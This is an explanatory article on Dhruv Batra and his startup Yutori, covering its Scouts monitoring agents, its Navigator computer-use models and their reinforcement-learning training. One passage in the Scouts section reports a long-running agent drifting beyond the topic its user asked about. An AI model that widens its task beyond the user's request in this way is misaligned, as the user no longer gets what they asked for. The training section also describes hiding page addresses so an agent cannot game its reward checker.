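# Dhruv Batra, Yutori and the building of autonomous web agents

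## How Yutori began: founders, aim and first funding (2024 to March 2025)

Dhruv Batra is an AI researcher and the chief scientist of Yutori, a San Francisco startup that builds AI agents to operate websites for people. He founded it in 2024 with Devi Parikh and Abhishek Das, who had worked with him at Meta and, before that, at Georgia Tech. Its first product, Scouts, monitors the web for information its users want. A later one, Delegate, carries out tasks, and both run on Navigator, a family of models that the company trains in-house. Yutori's name is a Japanese word for having the mental room to think.

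A web agent is an AI system that carries out a task on websites by reading pages and taking actions such as clicking and typing. On the podcast Chain of Thought in 2026, Batra gave the example of finding out what it costs to ship a product to someone's house. Online shops show that figure only after the customer puts the item in the cart and types in a zip code, so an agent has to take the same steps.

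Programs often get each other's data through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data or actions from another without using the visible page. Flight aggregators, for example, have APIs that take a query and return a structured list. In the conference talk *Computer-use models will agentify the web, not APIs*, Batra (2026) contrasted this with a restaurant whose menu is online only as image files, so no program can request its gluten-free dishes.

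The DOM (document object model) is the browser's internal, code-level representation of a webpage. An agent that reads code can miss information that is obvious on the screen. In the talk, Batra gives the example of a shop's drop-down list of metal cubes. A shopper sees at once that three are sold out and one is in stock, but the HTML, the code from which the browser builds the page, contains neither "sold out" nor "available". The browser fetches the stock count separately, and a script greys out any cube with a count of zero.

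The large models behind such agents acquire their general abilities in pre-training, which is expensive and uses enormous quantities of data. Post-training adapts an existing general model to particular work, either by having it imitate examples (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding it for success (reinforcement learning). A small company can skip pre-training if it starts from an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run and retrain it. Batra, like many people in the field, usually calls such models "open source".

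### What Batra brought from robotics

Batra entered AI research in 2005 and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in machine learning for computer vision. He then held a post at Georgia Tech while also working at Meta for eight years. According to his curriculum vitae, he became a senior director at FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, in August 2021. He led the lab's work on embodied AI, which there meant AI for robots and smart glasses. A TWIML AI profile from those years, *Dhruv Batra*, describes his long-term goal as developing agents that see, talk, act and reason about the consequences of their actions.

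Batra first worked on AI that could see and talk. In 2015 he and his collaborators introduced visual question answering, the task of answering any open-ended question about any natural image, together with a dataset and a way of scoring answers. Early systems did badly. In an interview with CPO Club in autumn 2025, Batra recalled that a model shown a green banana would call it yellow, because most bananas in its training data were yellow and it barely used the picture. By 2021 the best systems matched human agreement on that dataset, and the organisers stopped running their annual competition. One of his teams at FAIR later built an early image question-answering model that Meta's product group shipped on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which let wearers ask about things they were looking at, such as a monument.

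His teams worked on acting by training virtual robots in Habitat, a 3D simulator, and then putting the results on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Robots and glasses belonged to one research group because both depend on a camera that shows the world from the point of view of the robot or wearer moving through it. A robot perceives, acts, and then has to perceive again because its action has changed what is in front of it. Batra describes a browser agent in the same terms. It looks at the page, clicks, and then looks at the resulting page.

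Errors in such a loop compound. A car that drifts slightly from its lane has a harder problem than it had a second earlier, and an agent in the wrong part of a website will not find its answer there. If a task takes thirty steps and the agent can never recover from a mistake, it completes about 74% of its tasks at 99% accuracy per step and about 21% at 95%. Real agents can often go back, so these figures are a worst case, but they show why Batra puts such weight on recovery. When a long task fails, it is also hard to know which earlier step was to blame, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the credit assignment problem.

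A web agent can make mistakes that it cannot undo, such as submitting a form that may not reopen or making an unwanted purchase. Roboticists face the same problem because robots can break themselves or hurt people, so they use simulation for practice. In an interview carried by OODA Loop (2023), given while he was still at Meta, Batra saw generative AI as a source of such practice, producing images, 3D scenes and simulated experiences for robots to learn from. He told CPO Club that Yutori likewise trains its agents on replicas of websites when a task involves submitting or buying something.

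This second lesson has carried over less well than the first. By 2026 Batra was telling Chain of Thought that Yutori in many cases trains on live websites instead, because a copy can reproduce the look of a site but not the hidden system behind its search box. Physics is roughly the same in every kitchen, but each website has its own back end, which outsiders can't see.

### The founding and the seed round

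Before the three founders started the company, Parikh and Batra had married in 2010, Batra had supervised Das's doctorate, and the three had met for years over weekly dinners where they often discussed a startup built around AI agents, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-Meta AI leaders debut an agent that scours the web for you*. The title of Das's thesis, *Building Agents that can See, Talk, and Act*, includes three of the four abilities in Batra's own research goal.

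Parikh left Meta in the last week of March 2024. She had been a senior director leading research on generative media and multimodal language models. In *The ‘Meta AI mafia’ brain drain continues*, Goldman (2024) quoted her as nervous about giving up such a job at such a time. Das left FAIR in the same few weeks, saying only that he wanted to build something new, and Batra joined them a couple of months later. Parikh and Das became co-chief executives and Batra took the research role. According to focal podcast's *The Horizontal vs Vertical AI Debate*, Das had a working product for a narrower market and abandoned it to work on general web agents.

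Yutori announced itself on 27 March 2025 with $15 million in seed funding. Radical Ventures led the round and Felicis joined it. *Announcing Yutori's mission and Seed funding round* (Das, Parikh and Batra, 2025) lists individual backers including Jeff Dean of Google, the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, the investors Elad Gil and Sarah Guo, and the heads of the software companies Replit and Vercel. Yutori (2025) said in its press release that it would use the money to develop its technical approach, hire engineers and designers, and prepare a first product.

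Yutori called that approach "agent-first" in its press release. It argued that in applications built around a language model, errors compound over a chain of actions until the result is useless. Yutori proposed to post-train open models specifically for acting, to have several agents work on parts of a task in parallel, and to design the interface along with the models. Batra said in the release that on a web so changeable and noisy, "mistakes are inevitable and the key agentic skill is resilience". Yutori also promised "superhuman performance", a phrase Batra used too, but the release included no measurements to support it.

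Rob Toews, the Radical Ventures partner behind the deal, told Goldman that at this early stage the quality of the team matters more than the idea, the product or the market. Yutori then had a team of fifteen, including recruits from Meta, Google and Tesla. The round is therefore good evidence that people who know the field respected the founders, but almost no evidence of whether web agents would work.

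As of November 2026, Yutori's *We're reimagining how people interact with the web* also lists Samsung Next, Valia Ventures, SVA and the investor Scott Belsky as additional backers, without amounts or dates. Yutori does not appear to have announced a second round. The focal podcast description gives the total raised as "over $15 million", which may reflect a small addition to the seed round or just loose wording.

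### A chief of staff for everyone

In their joint announcement, the founders said they aimed to give everyone an AI "chief-of-staff" that reliably handles everyday digital tasks, from ordering groceries to coordinating a group trip. Explaining the motivation, Parikh told Reuters that chatbots do not do things in a way that reduces people's work (Tong, 2025, *Former Meta executives raise $15 million for AI assistant startup*).

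Batra has gone further when speaking alone. In Stack Overflow's *AI agents for your digital chores*, a podcast interview from October 2025, he imagined a future in which "no human has to interact with a webpage again". Each person would talk to one assistant that knows their circumstances, and that assistant would send a team of agents to the websites. He compared browsing by hand to riding a horse, which people may still do for fun but not for transport. When he left Meta, he had posted a broader version, in which an AI assistant would mediate every interaction with the digital and physical worlds.

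His account of how soon this might happen has since become more guarded, or at least more specific. In 2026 he told Chain of Thought that the web is like a road that human drivers and machines will share for a long time. The two accounts are compatible if the first describes the eventual outcome and the second the period before it. But a company planning for that shared period has to build a different product from one planning for a web without human users, because the websites its agents visit will still be designed for people to look at. On its page of November 2026, Yutori still describes a future in which people delegate tasks to background agents instead of browsing, though it doesn't use the phrase "chief of staff" there.

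### Why start in 2024

Hannah Clark, the CPO Club interviewer, asked Batra, who could have founded a robotics company, why he had chosen web agents and why now. He said hindsight might be colouring his answer. He argued that AI systems could now hold a conversation and draw on broad knowledge of the world, and that perception, at least on the web, had matured enough for a model to take a screenshot and work out what each button does. Open models had also removed the largest expense, because Yutori could start with post-training. A few years earlier, a web-agent startup would have had to pre-train its own model, which Batra considers a different kind of business, with different needs for capital, computing power and data.

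Batra also expects digital assistants to arrive before physical ones, because developers can revise and test software far faster than machinery. He cannot imagine people having robots in their homes while still typing their own names into web forms.

He supported this with the history of self-driving cars. DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its first Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles in the desert in 2004, and no car finished. Several university teams finished in 2005. By his reckoning, people in San Francisco couldn't summon a Waymo until 2023 or 2024, and universal availability might be another decade off. (Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020, so the wait there was about fifteen years.) He thinks household robots are now somewhere near the start of a similar timeline.

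This is a persuasive argument against founding a robotics company in 2024, but a weaker argument that web agents will escape the same fate, because hardware was not the only cause of the delay in self-driving cars. The cars of 2005 could already steer and brake well. Much of the remaining work was getting software to cope with rare situations in an environment nobody controls, where some mistakes cannot be undone, which is very close to Batra's own description of the web. Web agents do have an advantage on read-only tasks, which gather information and change nothing on the site, because an agent that misreads a page can try again with a little more computing time. This advantage mostly disappears for purchases and bookings.

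Yutori's release dates so far support him. The company released Scouts, which only reads, in June 2025, little more than a year after Parikh left Meta, and Delegate in April 2026. Robotics companies don't go from founding to public release of a general consumer product that quickly. But releasing a product is easier than making it reliable, and driverless cars took so long because they had to be reliable.

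The premise about open models has also held up, with complications. In June 2025 Yutori was building on Meta's Llama, among other models. About a year later, Batra said that Chinese companies had replaced Meta as publishers of strong models. Post-training also costs money. Batra told Chain of Thought that he was paying more for Nvidia's H100 chips, then three or four years old, than when he had signed contracts a year earlier. Yutori's rivals can also use the same free models.

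### Batra on AGI

None of this requires artificial general intelligence, and Batra has criticized the way people use that term. He discussed it in most detail in the Stack Overflow interview published on 14 October 2025. His standard was the goal of AI's founders in the 1950s, an intelligent agent that can interact with the world and accomplish goals, and he said it was still far off.

He had no objection to the term AGI as people revived it in the 2010s. Research on vision, language and robotics had split into separate fields whose methods were useless to one another, and calling for generality was a way of pushing back. He objected to what he called a later "opportunistic redefinition" of the term. Over the previous two or three years, he said, people had quietly dropped robotics from the definition, then touch, and perhaps the understanding of video, until AGI meant roughly what current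 systems could do with text, code and other digital material. He declined to say that current methods would reach a limit, because he could not predict that far ahead.

As a former head of robotics research, Batra has an obvious reason to want robots counted, but the point does not depend on who makes it. Progress in mathematics or programming since October 2025 would not refute it, because he had already granted that digital systems were advancing quickly. Yutori depends only on that digital progress. In the same interview, Batra said that the field had built general-purpose machines for interacting with digital content, though not yet with the physical world, and that this was enough to rethink how people use the web.

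Batra's view of AGI seems settled. According to the biography in AI Engineer's *Dhruv Batra*, he had already published an essay in 2024 on the limits of the term "large language model", which treated such systems as learners of symbol sequences and distinguished them from the harder problems of seeing and physical control. He does not appear to have revised or repeated his AGI remarks in 2026, and neither his conference talk nor his long Chain of Thought interview that year mentions the subject. He talked there about specialisation. He expects different kinds of digital work to call for different kinds of model, much as species adapt to niches, and he counts operating a screen as one such niche.

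## Scouts: monitoring the web without acting on it (from June 2025)

Yutori released its first product, Scouts, on 10 June 2025, free but with a waiting list. A user describes what to watch for in ordinary language, and a team of agents checks the web on a schedule and sends an email when they find it. The examples in Yutori's *Introducing Scouts* (2025) included August flights to Tokyo under $900 and price drops on the Nintendo Switch 2. The agents only read web pages and did not log in to accounts, buy anything or make bookings. Batra told Goldman that the product was "an experiment" to learn how people would use autonomous agents. The waiting list ended on 10 December, according to Yutori's changelog, *What's New* (2026).

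### From request to email

Das's own Scout watched for a free tennis court in San Francisco's Buena Vista Park on Mondays at 7:30 a.m. When one came up, he got an email and booked the court himself. Yutori's *Building the proactive, multi-agent architecture powering Scouts* (2025) explains most of what happens to such a request.

The system must first determine how often to check the web. Batra described Scouts to Stack Overflow as "agentic search wrapped in a cron job" (a cron job is a program that a computer runs on a fixed schedule). Users can set a frequency, but Batra said the system should also be able to infer one from the request and the results of earlier checks. Data that changes with the stock market is worth checking only while the market is open. A band's tour dates need checking once a day or once a week, but a popular tennis slot may be booked within minutes.

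At the scheduled time, a model called the orchestrator, which has the whole request, turns it into step-by-step instructions for subagents, each with its own tools. Yutori's first version used a single agent for everything. Search results overflowed its context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and its work got worse as the context filled. In the new design, the subagents search widely and the orchestrator discards stale or irrelevant results. Simple jobs, such as reading a price off a page, go to cheaper models. An average run uses 76 agents and about a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Splitting the work also introduces errors, which Yutori compares to the telephone game. Facts get distorted as agents pass them along, and unsupported claims can end up in the final report.

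The subagents use APIs where they exist. Batra's favourite example of a site without one is another San Francisco tennis site, for Golden Gate Park, which he says an independent developer built. It belongs to the long tail of the web, the many small sites that matter mainly in aggregate. Scouts use a browser agent running on Yutori's Navigator model for these sites.

A browser agent is about 1,000 times slower than an API call, so Yutori instructs its agents to use browser agents last. A Scout looking for Taylor Swift tickets under $100 starts with one ordinary search to find the resellers, reads the text of the promising pages, and then sends one or two browser agents to the best ones. If the tickets are not on sale yet, it stops after the search. Booking pages are an exception, because their plain text can show appointments as free when they are not. To check whether Monday at 7:30 is free,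 an agent has to open the calendar and select Monday.

Before emailing a user about a free court, the agents search an archive of the Scout's past reports to check that the user hasn't already heard about it. *Yutori*, a case study by DBOS, which supplies the software that runs these workflows, describes the requirement that each user get a notice exactly once, since a missing alert is a product failure and a duplicate is an annoyance. The software saves its progress so a run can resume after a crash. Parikh added in *Why The Future Of AI Runs Quietly In The Background*, a January 2026 interview in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, that the system retries failed steps automatically and switches to another browser provider if one breaks down. Users can also inspect the steps behind a report, including the pages visited and the filters applied.

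Yutori supported two of these design choices with demonstrations, both using a request for recent material on computer-use models. In the first, a subagent given only the user's request and a date limit returned six results, most of them outdated or irrelevant. Given the orchestrator's expanded instructions, it returned fourteen, most of them relevant. The second tested an instruction to keep trying after errors. Without the instruction, an agent whose searches of X failed four times out of six did not retry and found two posts; with it, the agent found nine.

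These are single runs, and the full outputs, which Yutori published, are less flattering than its summary. At least four of the nine posts promote one company's product. The persistent agent reported nothing relevant on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, although the other agent had found a post there from the same week that Yutori calls good. The run with expanded instructions credited two unrelated papers to the same person, apparently because both were on that person's online reading list. The orchestrator later filters results for date and relevance, but this would not catch a wrong author.

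### Why a simple chore is hard

Simple web chores are hard for reasons Batra knew from robotics: errors compound, it is difficult to tell which step caused a failure, and some mistakes cannot be undone. The chores also require perception that people take for granted. Batra told CPO Club that anyone who has used a booking site knows a greyed-out time slot is taken, even though it isn't labeled as taken. A model trained on many books may not have learned this, because the convention exists only on the screen.

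Errors compound more as tasks get longer. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time but cannot recover from mistakes would complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time. On the focal podcast, Das used a lower figure of 90% per step. At that rate, even a ten-step task would succeed only about 35% of the time.

Retrying a read-only task can make a mediocre agent dependable, though it takes some extra computing. Suppose an agent finds the right answer 80% of the time, each attempt is independent, and a reliable check can tell a good answer from a bad one. The chance that three attempts all fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the system succeeds about 99% of the time.

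Assuming that attempts are independent is optimistic, though. Suppose half of the failures come from something that never changes, such as a site that blocks automated visitors or a calendar the model always misreads. Then one task in ten fails however often the agent tries, and three attempts bring the success rate to only about 90%. Yutori's practice of switching tools and browser providers makes sense because a second attempt helps most when it differs from the first.

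None of this helps with a write action, one that changes something in the world, such as a purchase, a booking or a sent message. If an agent buys the wrong ticket and tries again, the user may end up with two tickets.

### Read first, ask for trust later

Batra therefore thinks a company should begin with read-only tasks, ask for no logins or card details, and tell users plainly what the product cannot do. It should ask for more access and authority only after the user has seen some value, a progression he calls the "staircase of trust". Someone whose Scout reports that a favourite artist is coming to town will want a ticket next, and a recruiter who learns that a candidate has changed jobs will want a draft of the first email. He thinks a company takes an extreme risk if its app requires access to a user's inbox and calendar before it has done anything for them, even if the demonstration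 goes viral.

The episode notes of Das's interview on focal podcast suggest that the founders learned at least part of this rule by experiment. Yutori had built an agent that ordered food on DoorDash from start to finish, but never shipped it. Errors compounded, an agent trained on a single website tended to memorise it instead of learning skills that carried over to others, and some tasks turned out to be ones people enjoy and do not want automated. Das concluded that a product should limit what its agents do, but not which websites they do it on.

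Scouts could monitor anything on the public web, but they did nothing else. Batra told CPO Club that they would not book, buy, make slides, write code or do homework. He set these limits because of what he calls the jagged nature of intelligence, meaning that a system can excel at one task and fail at another that looks no harder. His example in autumn 2025 was chatbots that could answer olympiad mathematics questions and still say that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. He explained that this misleads people because human abilities tend to come in familiar bundles, so someone who meets a chemist with a doctorate can safely assume that the chemist can compare two decimals. An AI system's abilities depend on what it has been trained on, so users can infer little from its success on one request about how it will handle the next.

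An empty text box makes this worse because it gives users no idea what to ask. If the company has promised that its agent can do anything, they will ask for things it can't do, get frustrated and leave. Batra blames competition for the temptation to overpromise, since ChatGPT answers any question and people now expect the same of everything else. Scouts also begin with a text box, but it is labeled with the kind of request to enter. But when Yutori opened Scouts to write actions in April 2026, it told users in unsigned release notes that "if you can do it in a browser, your agent can too", which is very close to the promise Batra had warned against six months earlier.

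Even agents that only read pages add to the load on the websites they visit. When Ryan Donovan, the Stack Overflow host, raised this, Batra accepted that it was true of Scouts but distinguished them from scrapers that take content and give nothing back. He argued that a person had sent the agent and would otherwise have opened the page on a laptop. That argument is fair for a single errand but less convincing for monitoring. Das had promoted Scouts to Goldman with the example of checking a gym's schedule every 20 minutes, adding that "no human wants to sit down and do that", so most of those visits would not have happened without the agent.

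### Judging whether a Scout did well

Yutori's staff have labelled individual clicks as right or wrong, but Batra found those labels too noisy to be much use, because there is often more than one good route through a website. One person types into the search box and another goes straight to the right tab, and marking either choice wrong teaches the model something false.

Checking the finished task works better. An agent may have to click through many pages to find out whether a restaurant has a table at 6:30. But if it returns a screenshot showing the free table, anyone can confirm the answer at a glance. Batra calls this difference the generator-verifier gap. The gap also makes retries useful, because a system gains little from producing three answers if it cannot recognise a good one.

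The gap is widest when the agent has found nothing. No screenshot can prove a report that no new AI regulation passed anywhere last week, and checking it means repeating the search. This is a serious limitation for a monitoring product, since on most days the correct report is that nothing has happened.

Scouts can also raise false alarms. Yutori wrote in its December post that even if a model makes the right judgement 90% of the time, the remaining 10% is enough to put wrong findings in front of users. For example, if a Scout runs daily for a month, the event it is watching for happens once, and the Scout wrongly reports it on a tenth of the other days, the user gets one true alert and about three false ones. In an example Yutori gives of such an error, a truncated search result mentions both a startup's $10 billion round and OpenAI, and a model may conclude that OpenAI invested. Yutori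 therefore has its agents weigh who is making a claim and compare independent sources.

Users also judge the reports. From early on they could mark a report with a thumbs up or down. They have been able to reply to reports by email since November 2025 and comment in the web app since January 2026. For example, someone who asked for startups that have raised money might add that defence companies don't count. The system turns this written feedback into standing guidelines for later runs, which users have been able to read and edit since February 2026. Das said on the focal podcast that everyone on the team takes a turn reading user feedback in a weekly rota.

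Batra prefers written comments to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which he finds too coarse. He compared such a rating to an editor returning a document marked only "fix it". But he also thinks a company can't treat its customers as quality testers. They will put in the effort only if each comment visibly makes the assistant more personal to them. Many comments also express a preference where there is no right answer, as when someone has grown bored with one side of a story. Comments alone can't solve the problem of missed alerts, because users complain about false alerts but rarely find out that a court became available and no email was sent.

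Software companies often settle such questions with an A/B test, which shows different versions to two groups of users, or two answers to one user, and measures which does better. Batra told CPO Club that this doesn't work for purchases, because nobody wants an agent to buy the same thing twice. His objection is sound for tests that show one person two results. A company could still give each group of customers a different version of the agent, with one purchase per person, but customers in the worse group would then get wrong orders.

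### Drift over weeks and months

In the same interview, Batra said that a Scout, which may run for months, can drift into tracking something other than what the user asked for, and that this problem was still open. He said nobody had built agents that run for so long and then rewarded them for success or failure over the whole period.

Batra's longest-running Scout shows why this is hard to define. Around the time of the launch, he had asked for future news about Meta's deal to bring in the co-founder of Scale AI, a data company. Over ten weeks the Scout moved on to the superintelligence lab that Meta set up afterwards, then to the researchers the lab was hiring, then to the labs and startups those people had left, and finally to people quitting the new lab. Batra described this to Stack Overflow as a success, with the agent following a story as it unfolded. Read literally, though, the request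 covered little of it, and a reader who cared only about the Scale deal would have considered the same emails noise. To penalise drift in training, a developer would need to know which kind of reader the user was, and couldn't tell from the original request.

By December Yutori had identified one cause in how it gave agents their past reports. In an early version, each run began with the latest reports pasted into the agent's context, so that it would know what it had already told the user. If one of those reports covered a particular state's AI law, a Scout meant to follow AI regulation worldwide would search for more about that law, its sponsors and the lawsuits over it, and neglect the rest of the world. Yutori replaced the pasted reports with the searchable archive. An agent now searches it by keyword for names, dates and figures, refines the search a few times, and copies only the relevant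 passages into its context.

Yutori reports that this leaves "surprisingly few failure modes", but does not give a count. The fix is sensible for agents that focus too much on their past reports. It does not provide a way to reward an agent for staying useful over several months, which Batra had said was missing.

### Prices, and the missing evidence

At launch Yutori had no plans to charge for its products, but by May 2026 it was selling subscriptions at $20, $40 and $100 a month alongside a free tier. A customer who used the whole allowance on Scouts would get an estimated 300, 650 or 1,800 runs, at between five and a half and seven cents each. Developers pay 35 cents a run, according to Yutori's *Pricing*, or $10.50 a month for a daily check. Either the consumer runs are much lighter than the 76-agent average or developers are paying several times as much for the same thing.

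Frequent checking is expensive at either rate. Checking Das's gym schedule every 20 minutes around the clock would take 2,160 runs in a 30-day month. That many runs would cost a developer $756 and would exceed the estimate for the $100 plan. Batra says that a Scout should judge for itself how often to look, and that decision can change the cost considerably.

There is very little evidence of how well Scouts work. Yutori does not appear to have published a user count or a success rate, and no independent test seems to exist. The scores it publishes for Navigator measure the browser model on set tasks, so they don't show whether a Scout detects the right things over several months.

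The public comments are few and mostly friendly. On *Scouts by Yutori*, the December launch page on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, one user found Scouts very helpful for hearing about San Francisco apartments as soon as they were listed. Another objected to giving personal details before seeing any results, an argument Batra makes himself. Yutori replied that it needs to know where to send a Scout's updates. A commenter on Product Hunt's *Scouts for iOS*, from March 2026, wanted always-on monitoring but complained about the noise problem. People choose whether to comment on a launch page, so these comments can't show how often Scouts fail. A proper test would start from a list of events known to have happened and measure how many a Scout reported, how late it reported them, and how many false alerts it sent.

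## Navigator: training models to operate websites and computers (November 2025 to August 2026)

The browser agents in Scouts run on Navigator, a family of computer-use models, which are trained to operate a browser or a whole computer through its screen and sometimes through code. Yutori released two browser models, n1 in November 2025 and n1.5 in May 2026, and then n2, which operates whole desktops, in August 2026. The company needs such models only if website owners keep building mainly for people, and researchers disagree about whether website owners should.

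### Will websites build APIs for agents?

In his 2026 conference talk, Batra agreed that agents will soon do more on the web than people do. He called it "delusional" to expect the web's many less popular sites to provide APIs for agents. The few hundred most popular sites probably will, since they have the money and the incentive, and they may charge agents for access.

Batra's main example, besides shipping prices that appear only in the cart, is a company that wants to know which American school districts are buying laptops. He estimates that there are fifteen to twenty thousand districts, each with its own website. One posts its purchasing documents as scanned PDFs. Another releases them only in response to a freedom-of-information request. Its staff scan the emailed request, upload the scan to Google Drive and attach the documents to it. Batra doubts that such an office will set up a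 server for AI agents.

He makes the same point by comparing the web to a shared road. Driverless cars would be much easier to build if they had their own lanes with sensors in the surface, but rebuilding the roads would have cost too much, so the cars had to learn to drive among people.

Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) recommended the opposite course in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*. They wanted researchers to design an "agentic web interface" that sites would offer alongside the page for people. It would send an agent a compact description of the page, accept high-level actions such as sorting a list, restrict access to sensitive data, and make agents queue so that they don't slow the site down for everyone else. They objected to screenshots because these leave out whatever is inside a closed menu, and to the full DOM because it can exceed a million tokens, at which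 size a 20-step task would cost about $40 with GPT-4.1. They also objected that ordinary APIs usually allow fewer actions than the page does. They deliberately offered no prototype, leaving the design to a wider group.

They argue that site owners would adopt the interface because it would save them the work of handling agent traffic, and because coding agents could make it cheap to build. That is a plausible incentive for a large shop but a weak one for a school district whose site few agents visit.

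Conor Bronsdon, the host of Chain of Thought, argued to Batra that roads change slowly because they are physical, but coding agents could rewrite every school district's website. Or, he suggested, a few specialised agents could gather the contents of badly built sites and offer them to all other agents through one API. Batra agreed that software changes faster than roads, but said some of the resistance to change comes from how people organise themselves, and "coding agents don't solve that". Even if an agent could write a complete operating system tomorrow, he said, laptop makers would not all ship it.

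This is a good answer to the first suggestion, because someone in each district would still have to approve and maintain the new site. It doesn't answer the second, because an aggregator doesn't need anyone's approval. But an aggregator would need software that can read thousands of oddly built websites, so it would be a customer or competitor of Yutori rather than a counterexample to its argument. Batra describes something similar at the end of his talk. He expects hundreds of browsers to click through websites in the background and return a structured result, which the caller could treat as an API.

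Lù and colleagues are also recommending what people should build, while Batra is predicting what site owners will do, so both could be right. OpenAI's recent product decisions fit Batra's prediction. According to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as a model that navigates software much as a person does, so that developers don't have to build an integration for every application.

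### Why Yutori chose screenshots

An agent using a web page made for people can still read the page's code. Yutori argued against relying on that code in an unsigned November 2025 post, *The bitter lesson for web agents*. The title refers to a 2019 essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods that take advantage of more computing power eventually beat systems built on human expertise.

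The post's first example is an nba.com page showing that the Minnesota Timberwolves beat the Brooklyn Nets 125–109. The initial HTML has an empty placeholder where the score should be. A few hundred milliseconds later, the browser requests the score from another address and fills it in, so an agent that reads only the initial HTML never finds the score.

Waiting and then reading the finished DOM fixes this. But that fails on the metal-cube shop from Batra's talk, whose DOM never marks a size as sold out. (According to the post, the stock counts arrive with the page, inside a block of script. Batra later said they came in a separate request.) A text-only agent therefore needs a different method for each site, while a screenshot shows the answer on both.

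Yutori also found that the DOM takes many tokens to process. A sample of 250 pages that Scouts had visited averaged about 158,000 tokens per page. At 115 page interactions a day, one Scout would use about 18 million tokens. Developers can save tokens by showing the agent only the clickable elements, but the filters make mistakes. One popular library misses a button for exporting citations because the site's developer built it from a generic text element. Parikh made the same case for screenshots that month on TWIML AI's *Proactive Agents for the Web with Devi Parikh* (2025).

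These examples show that reading code can fail, but not that it fails more often than looking at the screen. A fair test would test one model with each kind of input, and Yutori's post reports no such test. *Webwright*, a paper by Lu, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Hong Kong, came closer, and its results favoured code. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a terminal in which it wrote programs to control a browser and received screenshots only when it requested them. It beat the same model choosing click positions from screenshots at every level of difficulty on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. On Odysseys, a benchmark of 200 longer browsing tasks, it scored 60.1% against 33.5%.

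Part of that gain may come from other features of Webwright, such as a check the agent must pass before declaring a task finished. The Microsoft team also conceded that clicking and typing are more general, since they work wherever a person can, and recommended them as a fallback when code fails.

### From clicks to code

Yutori has since moved some way towards code itself. n1 took in screenshots and produced only human-like actions such as clicks, typing and scrolling. *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) describes a model that can also inspect the DOM and write JavaScript to run in the page. For example, n1.5 can set a date a year away with a short program instead of pressing "next" twelve times. In Yutori's demonstrations, the new tools cut one form-filling task from two minutes to one and a data-gathering task from 22 steps to 5. If each step, whether code or a click, were 99% accurate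 and the model could not recover from errors, that reduction in steps would raise the chance of success from about 80% to 95%.

One of the published programs collects shoe sizes from a Nike product page. The page shows unavailable sizes in grey, so n1.5 wrote code that checks the colour of each label, treats one shade of grey as sold out, and returns a list of 17 sizes with three unavailable. If a human programmer had written this script, it would be the kind of site-specific patch that Yutori had warned against six months earlier.

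Batra's answer on Chain of Thought was that no human designs the patch. He said the model looks at the page, decides that code would be quicker, writes it, and checks the result on the screen, which remains the "source of truth". In other words, Yutori still does not hand-code how its agents read a page. This fits Sutton's argument well, since the model learns when code is useful. But it departs from the November post, which recommended that agents navigate the way people do and interact with the world in one consistent way.

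A screenshot also doesn't always show whether code has worked. On some modern sites, a program can put text into a form field without the site's own software registering it. The field looks filled in on the screenshot, but the site submits it empty.

n2 goes further from the original design. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) describes a model of 27 billion parameters that works across Linux, macOS and Windows, choosing at each step between the screen, the command line, other software tools and code of its own. Renaming 100 photos takes one short loop on the command line, against 100 rounds of right-clicking and typing. Yutori now says that models need not use computers through interfaces designed for humans. Batra gave his defence of pixels before n2 came out, and it applies less well there: after a batch of files has been renamed, a directory listing is better evidence than a picture of the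 desktop.

### Training n1, step by step

Yutori started n1 from Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model that handles images and text, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Yutori had earlier hired people to do web tasks while a browser extension recorded their clicks, but Batra said this did not scale.

In the first stage, which Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) calls mid-training, the model trained on a large collection of trajectories (the full sequences of observations and actions in a task), many of which were failures. The model steadily got better at predicting the actions in successful trajectories, but this did not reliably make it better at completing tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on clean, successful trajectories did reliably improve task completion. In these stages, Yutori included examples of checking progress, backing out of dead ends and recovering from mistakes.

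The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, on both live and simulated websites. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and the training method, GRPO, scored each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward was from the group's average. If 4 of the 16 succeed, and success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so Yutori discards tasks that are too easy or too hard.

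To encourage short routes, Yutori multiplies an action's reward by 0.995 for every step between that action and the end of the task. The first action of a successful attempt receives about 0.96 if the attempt takes ten steps and about 0.86 if it takes thirty.

An attempt often takes more than five minutes, and waiting for the slowest one leaves chips idle. Yutori therefore updates the model while attempts are still running, which made training three times faster. Some of the data then comes from slightly outdated versions of the model. To correct for this, the system weights each token by min(p_new / p_old, C), where p_new and p_old are the token's probabilities under the current and older versions, and C caps the weight so that a few tokens don't dominate the update.

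Yutori reports that reinforcement learning added 23 percentage points on Navi-Bench, its own benchmark, and 34 on a set of simulated shopping and travel sites called Westworld, with 30% fewer steps. In one example, the earlier model wrongly treated an order's existing delivery option as the fastest and clicked "Place your order". After reinforcement learning, the model checked first and chose a same-day slot.

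### Checking the agent with information it cannot see

Reinforcement learning on live websites needs a verifier, a check on whether each attempt succeeded. Batra's favourite trick is to read the page's address. Suppose the task is to find one-bedroom flats in San Francisco for under $3,500 a month. The agent, which sees only the screen, opens the filter menu, picks one bedroom and types 3500 as the maximum rent. On many sites, these choices then appear in the address, which might end in "bedrooms=1&max_price=3500". A short program compares those values with the task and gives a reward only if they match, so an agent that typed 35000 by mistake would get zero.

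Yutori hides the page's address from the agent during training because the agent might otherwise learn one site's naming scheme instead of how to use filters, which look similar across sites. The verifier can be specific to one site because only the agent has to work on new ones.

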